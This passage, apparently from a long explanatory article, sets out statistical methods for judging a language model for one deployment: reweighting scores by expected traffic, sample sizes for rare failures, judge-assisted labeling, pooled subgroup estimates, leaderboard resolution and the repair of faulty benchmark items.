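If the bank is unsure about its traffic, it only needs to calculate the score for each plausible forecast, because the score is a weighted sum. A second forecast of 40% fraud, 40% harassment and 20% self-harm gives a score of 93.6%, and any blend of the two forecasts gives a score between 91.8% and 93.6%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the shares themselves as uncertain, so doubt about the traffic widens the final interval.

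Reweighting depends on two conditions, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) states formally. The test data must cover every kind of input the deployment will receive, and the model's results on each kind must be the same in deployment as in testing. If the benchmark has no prompts about money laundering, reweighting can't make up for their absence. If the bank's customers disguise fraudulent requests better than the benchmark's writers did, the score will be too high even if the benchmark's fraud prompts get triple weight.

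The algebra behind reweighting is sound, but there is less evidence on how well a reweighted score predicts failures in a real service. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a more precise version of the deployment-weighted score. Their experiments test only the estimates for separate subgroups.

A service that is already running can use its own data, but users rarely rate responses, and those who do are not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adapts a method from opinion polling. It estimates quality for each topic, using data from other topics where ratings are scarce, and then weights the topics to correct for who gave feedback. This can correct for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but it's harder to correct for angry users rating more often than satisfied ones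 within the same topic.

### How many trials a subgroup needs

A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a year for a service that gets a million such requests.

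An evaluator needs about 6,000 trials to show this much for each of 20 subgroups, but each claim has its own 5% chance of error. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the evaluator can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement to 597 trials per subgroup, or about 12,000 in total.

Even a very good model would probably fail at least one trial. If its true failure rate is 0.1% in every subgroup, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials in one subgroup without a failure, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so in all 20. A test therefore has to allow for a few failures, which requires more trials. With one failure in a subgroup, the evaluator needs 473 trials instead of about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. The evaluator also needs to vary the prompts, because near-copies of the same prompt add much less information than the same number of distinct prompts.

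The same correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose a model's failure rate in one subgroup doubles from 5% to 10% after an upgrade, and the evaluator tests each version on a separate set of 300 prompts. A test at the 5% significance level would detect the change about 65% of the time, but only about 25% of the time after correction for 20 subgroups. A safety team may reasonably accept more false alarms in the first round and then retest every flagged subgroup.

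Finer subgroups make these problems worse. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that in surveys of human preferences, an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may rest on very few people.

Evaluators who write their own tests can at least make sure to include rare subgroups. *CoEval* (2026) generates new items from a list of attributes, such as topic and difficulty, and gives every combination the same minimum number of items. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four attributes with four levels each make 256 combinations, so a test of 1,000 items guarantees only three items for each.

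### Cheaper labels and earlier stopping

Human grading is often the main expense. In the work that includes the deployment-weighted score, Zhang and colleagues mainly develop a way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap signals, such as a judge model's scores. In its simplest form, with one signal, the estimate for a subgroup is

$$\hat r = \bar y_{L} - \beta\,(\bar s_{L} - \bar s_{T}),$$

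where $\bar y_L$ is the average of the trusted labels, $\bar s_L$ is the judge's average on the labeled responses, $\bar s_T$ is the judge's average on all responses, and $\beta$ measures how closely the judge follows the labels.

Suppose people grade 50 of 500 responses about fraud and find 90% of them safe. The judge gives those 50 an average of 94%, but gives all 500 an average of 91%, so the 50 were probably slightly safer than the full set by chance. With $\beta = 0.8$, the estimate falls to 87.6%. A judge that is too generous by the same amount everywhere doesn't bias the estimate, because the excess appears in both of the judge's averages and cancels.

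Across eight benchmarks and three models, this made subgroup estimates about as precise as they would be with 2.7 to 11 times as many trusted labels. The benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense, where answers are right or wrong. Judges may agree less closely with human labels on harmful requests, which would make the gain smaller. The people who supply the trusted labels must also grade a random sample, not the cases that look interesting.

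Evaluators can also save money by ending tests early on items where the model behaves consistently. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an evaluation that drops these items and uses the remaining trials on the others. But consistency is a poor reason to stop when failures are rare, because a model that fails 10% of the time would still give ten safe responses in a row about 35% of the time.

### Borrowing strength across subgroups

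When more trials are impossible, an evaluator can use what is known about other subgroups. A model that does well in most areas of medicine will probably do well in one more, even if the benchmark has only ten questions on it. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this idea in an empirical Bayes estimate. If $Z_g$ is the accuracy observed in subgroup $g$ and $f_g$ is the accuracy a regression predicts from the other data, the estimate is

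$$\hat\mu_g = B_g\, Z_g + (1-B_g)\, f_g, \qquad B_g = \frac{A}{A + \sigma_g^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of the observed accuracy, and $A$ measures how far subgroups typically are from the regression's predictions. Statisticians call the method "empirical" because the data determine $A$.

For example, a model gets 5 of 10 questions on a rare disease right, while the regression predicts 80% accuracy. The sampling variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 / 10 = 0.025$. If subgroups typically differ from the predictions by 10 points, $A$ is 0.01, so the observed accuracy gets 29% of the weight and the estimate is 71%. With 200 questions and the same accuracy, the observed accuracy would get 89% of the weight, and the estimate would be 53%.

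Fogliato and colleagues sampled small sets of questions from larger benchmarks and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, the estimate that combined the observed accuracy with a regression had a squared error about 30% lower on average than the observed accuracy alone and 20% lower than the regression alone. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than those for the observed accuracy.

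The gain shrinks as the subgroups grow. In a version of the experiment with 10 questions in every subgroup, the squared error was 19% lower than with the observed accuracy; with 50 questions, it was 14% lower. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, the squared error was 60% higher than with the observed accuracy, though both errors were tiny. All the models were small and from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

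Fogliato and colleagues report the total error without separating out the bias, but its source is clear from the formula. If the model's true accuracy on the rare disease is 50%, an estimate that puts 71% of the weight on a prediction of 80% will be about 21 percentage points too high on average. The method is least accurate for a subgroup unlike the others, which is often the kind a safety evaluator is looking for.

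The intervals have a similar weakness. They are designed to contain the true value 95% of the time on average across subgroups, whereas ordinary intervals are designed to do so in each subgroup. With 20 subgroups, intervals that always contained the true value for 19 and never for the last would still average 95%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that anyone who cares about only a few subgroups should not aim for the lowest average error. Pooled estimates are therefore well suited to mapping a model's strengths and weaknesses, but not to deciding that the model is safe in one dangerous category.

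### Which rankings a benchmark can settle

A leaderboard lists one model above another however small the gap between them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions a benchmark would need to settle each comparison. Because both models answer the same questions, only the ones on which they differ carry information. If the gap in accuracy is $\delta$ and the models differ on a share $d$ of the questions, the number needed is about

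$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. For a one-point gap, $N^*$ is about 7,800 if the models differ on 10% of the questions and about 23,500 if they differ on 30%.

Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than this. Among five small open-weight models on four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 comparisons between adjacently ranked models in the top ten were unresolved.

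| Gap on the Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

These limits do not apply to other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the top two models were only 1.2 points apart, but their answers were so similar that the gap could be distinguished from noise.

An unresolved comparison doesn't prove that two models are tied. The 80% requirement is stricter than ordinary statistical significance, so a gap can be significant and still unresolved. For example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 by one test and 0.054 by another. A buyer would be wise not to rely on this gap.

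Treating subjects as clusters raises the MMLU-Pro count from 4 to 6 of 9. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and about 430 questions would have been enough to separate them if all questions were independent. But the lead came largely from certain subjects, so clustering raises the requirement to about 13,600 questions. The stricter count suits readers who want to know which model would do better on new subjects, while the simpler one is enough for those who care only about these 14.

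Finding the best model is harder than comparing two, because the top scorer among many close models is likely to have been lucky. In simulations based on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes publishing a set of models that contains the true best with 95% confidence. On the leaderboard tasks, these sets had 8 to 35 models.

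The calculation needs only each model's result on each prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, free software that takes a spreadsheet of these results and marks statistical ties. The main drawback is a less exciting leaderboard, which may tell a buyer that any of 20 models could be the best instead of naming one winner. But that winner was partly a matter of luck, and the buyer can choose among the 20 on price or on results for one category.

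More questions would shrink these sets, but some doubt would remain. The reversals Zheng and Yang found between model families depended on which questions were in the test, so a larger test with the same mix would have the same bias.

### Repairing faulty items

A wrong answer key or a badly designed scoring rule lowers the scores of models that answered correctly. Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' results to decide which questions experts should read first:

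1. Collect the passes and failures of many models on every item.
2. Calculate how strongly success on each item goes with success on the others.
3. Rank the items from the weakest or most negative correlation upwards. If models that do well elsewhere tend to fail an item, the item may be faulty.
4. Have an expert read the items at the top of the list, together with some of the models' responses.

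The researchers tried this on nine benchmarks, with experts reading 50 items from each. Up to 84% of those items had real flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but the paper reports it as the maximum.

Repairing a benchmark can change how models rank. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after correction. Many of the faults were in the scoring. On one question whose answer was 7 dollars, the software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a review of the first 100 questions, about 30 had problems, nearly all of them grading errors. When many models get almost every question right, a model can fall to the bottom just because it formats its answers differently.

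Safety benchmarks also have faults. One AIR-Bench prompt tested whether models would produce a negative stereotype by asking for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better, so an operator who saw only the total score would have credited them with good judgment.

The method assumes that all items measure one thing. If a benchmark measures several, a sound item can look faulty because it measures one of the less common ones. HarmBench's copyright items might be flagged because passing them is only loosely related to passing the rest. An expert therefore has to confirm that an item is faulty before anyone deletes it. Otherwise, deleting flagged items could make the benchmark more consistent but remove the ones that revealed a separate weakness. Tests for DIF and person-fit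 can complement this method.

Finding invalid questions also takes a lot of data and labor. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, and their reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. A language model can do a first pass. OpenAI's o1 identified invalid GSM8K questions with 98% precision, but GSM8K was an easy case because strong models could already answer nearly all its questions correctly. Each repair also makes new scores incomparable with older ones unless someone regrades the old responses. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark makers' reactions had been "mixed", with many reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

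### Publishing the result of every item

Paired comparisons, reweighting and item repair all need results for individual items, which developers often don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers publish them by default, including the prompts, test conditions, responses and scores. To show this is feasible, it introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, all in one format.

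One of its examples is a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. The model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must infer what Emily fears. The items should differ only in difficulty, but they fell into three clusters according to the correct answer. One cluster contained only items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only items whose answer was "wolf". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, and the total score could not reveal this.

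The usual objection to publishing test items is that they end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and later scores then reflect memorization. The proposal's answer is that developers can filter out test items more easily if they know what the items are, and that outsiders can check for suspicious results. Its other suggestions are to keep some items secret, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after a delay.

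The first reply is persuasive only for developers who want to filter. The other safeguards also work against careless and dishonest developers, but they reduce the benefit. Results that come out a year later are too late for a buyer who has to choose a model now.

A compromise is to publish each model's pass or fail on every item, with a category label and a code number in place of the item's text. This would be enough for paired comparisons, reweighting and tests for DIF, and would give developers nothing to train on. It would not let outsiders judge whether an item is faulty, so some trusted reviewers would still need the text. For safety benchmarks, it would also avoid publishing responses that contain harmful instructions.

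A second objection is the extra work. Developers already have the responses, so they don't need to run the models again, but someone has to convert, check and upload the files, then maintain the shared archive. The proposal shows that such an archive can exist and that it reveals problems. We don't yet know whether buyers or regulators would make better decisions with it, though several of the audits described earlier were possible only because HELM publishes its item results.

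### Judging one model for one use

An operator can combine these remedies in the following order. The full sequence is untested, but several steps are well supported.

1. List the kinds of request the service will receive, their likely shares, and the highest failure rate it can accept for each. This step is a matter of judgment, and no benchmark can replace it.
2. Use overall scores to rule out clearly worse models, and treat unresolved gaps as ties. Kotawala's results support the second part. The idea of screening cheaply before a closer examination comes from medicine, where the procedure for obesity rests on expert consensus.
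3. Get the results for individual items if they are available, and read some passes as well as failures in the categories that matter. The item audits support this step strongly, because experts found many faults that the totals had hidden.
4. Reweight the category scores under two or three forecasts of the traffic. The arithmetic is exact, but it remains an assumption that users' requests resemble the benchmark's prompts.
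5. Run new tests with the service's own system prompt, filters and tools. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, plan for at least 300 varied trials in each category where a failure would be serious, and more if any trial fails. The bank above would need at least 900 for its three categories. Test some categories that already look safe as well. The sample sizes follow from probability theory, and the experiments with prompt formats and irrelevant text show that test conditions can change a model's answers.
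6. Use pooled estimates to decide where to test next, and base the decision about a dangerous category on that category's own results. Fogliato and colleagues' experiments support pooling for average accuracy. The exception for dangerous categories follows from the bias in the formula.
7. After launch, have people grade a random sample of real conversations, and run the same items again, several times each, whenever the vendor changes the model. Xu and Wu's comparison of three GPT models supports the repeated runs. Graded conversations are the most direct evidence of how the model behaves in the service, but they come too late to prevent the first failures, so a cautious operator will start with a small group of users.
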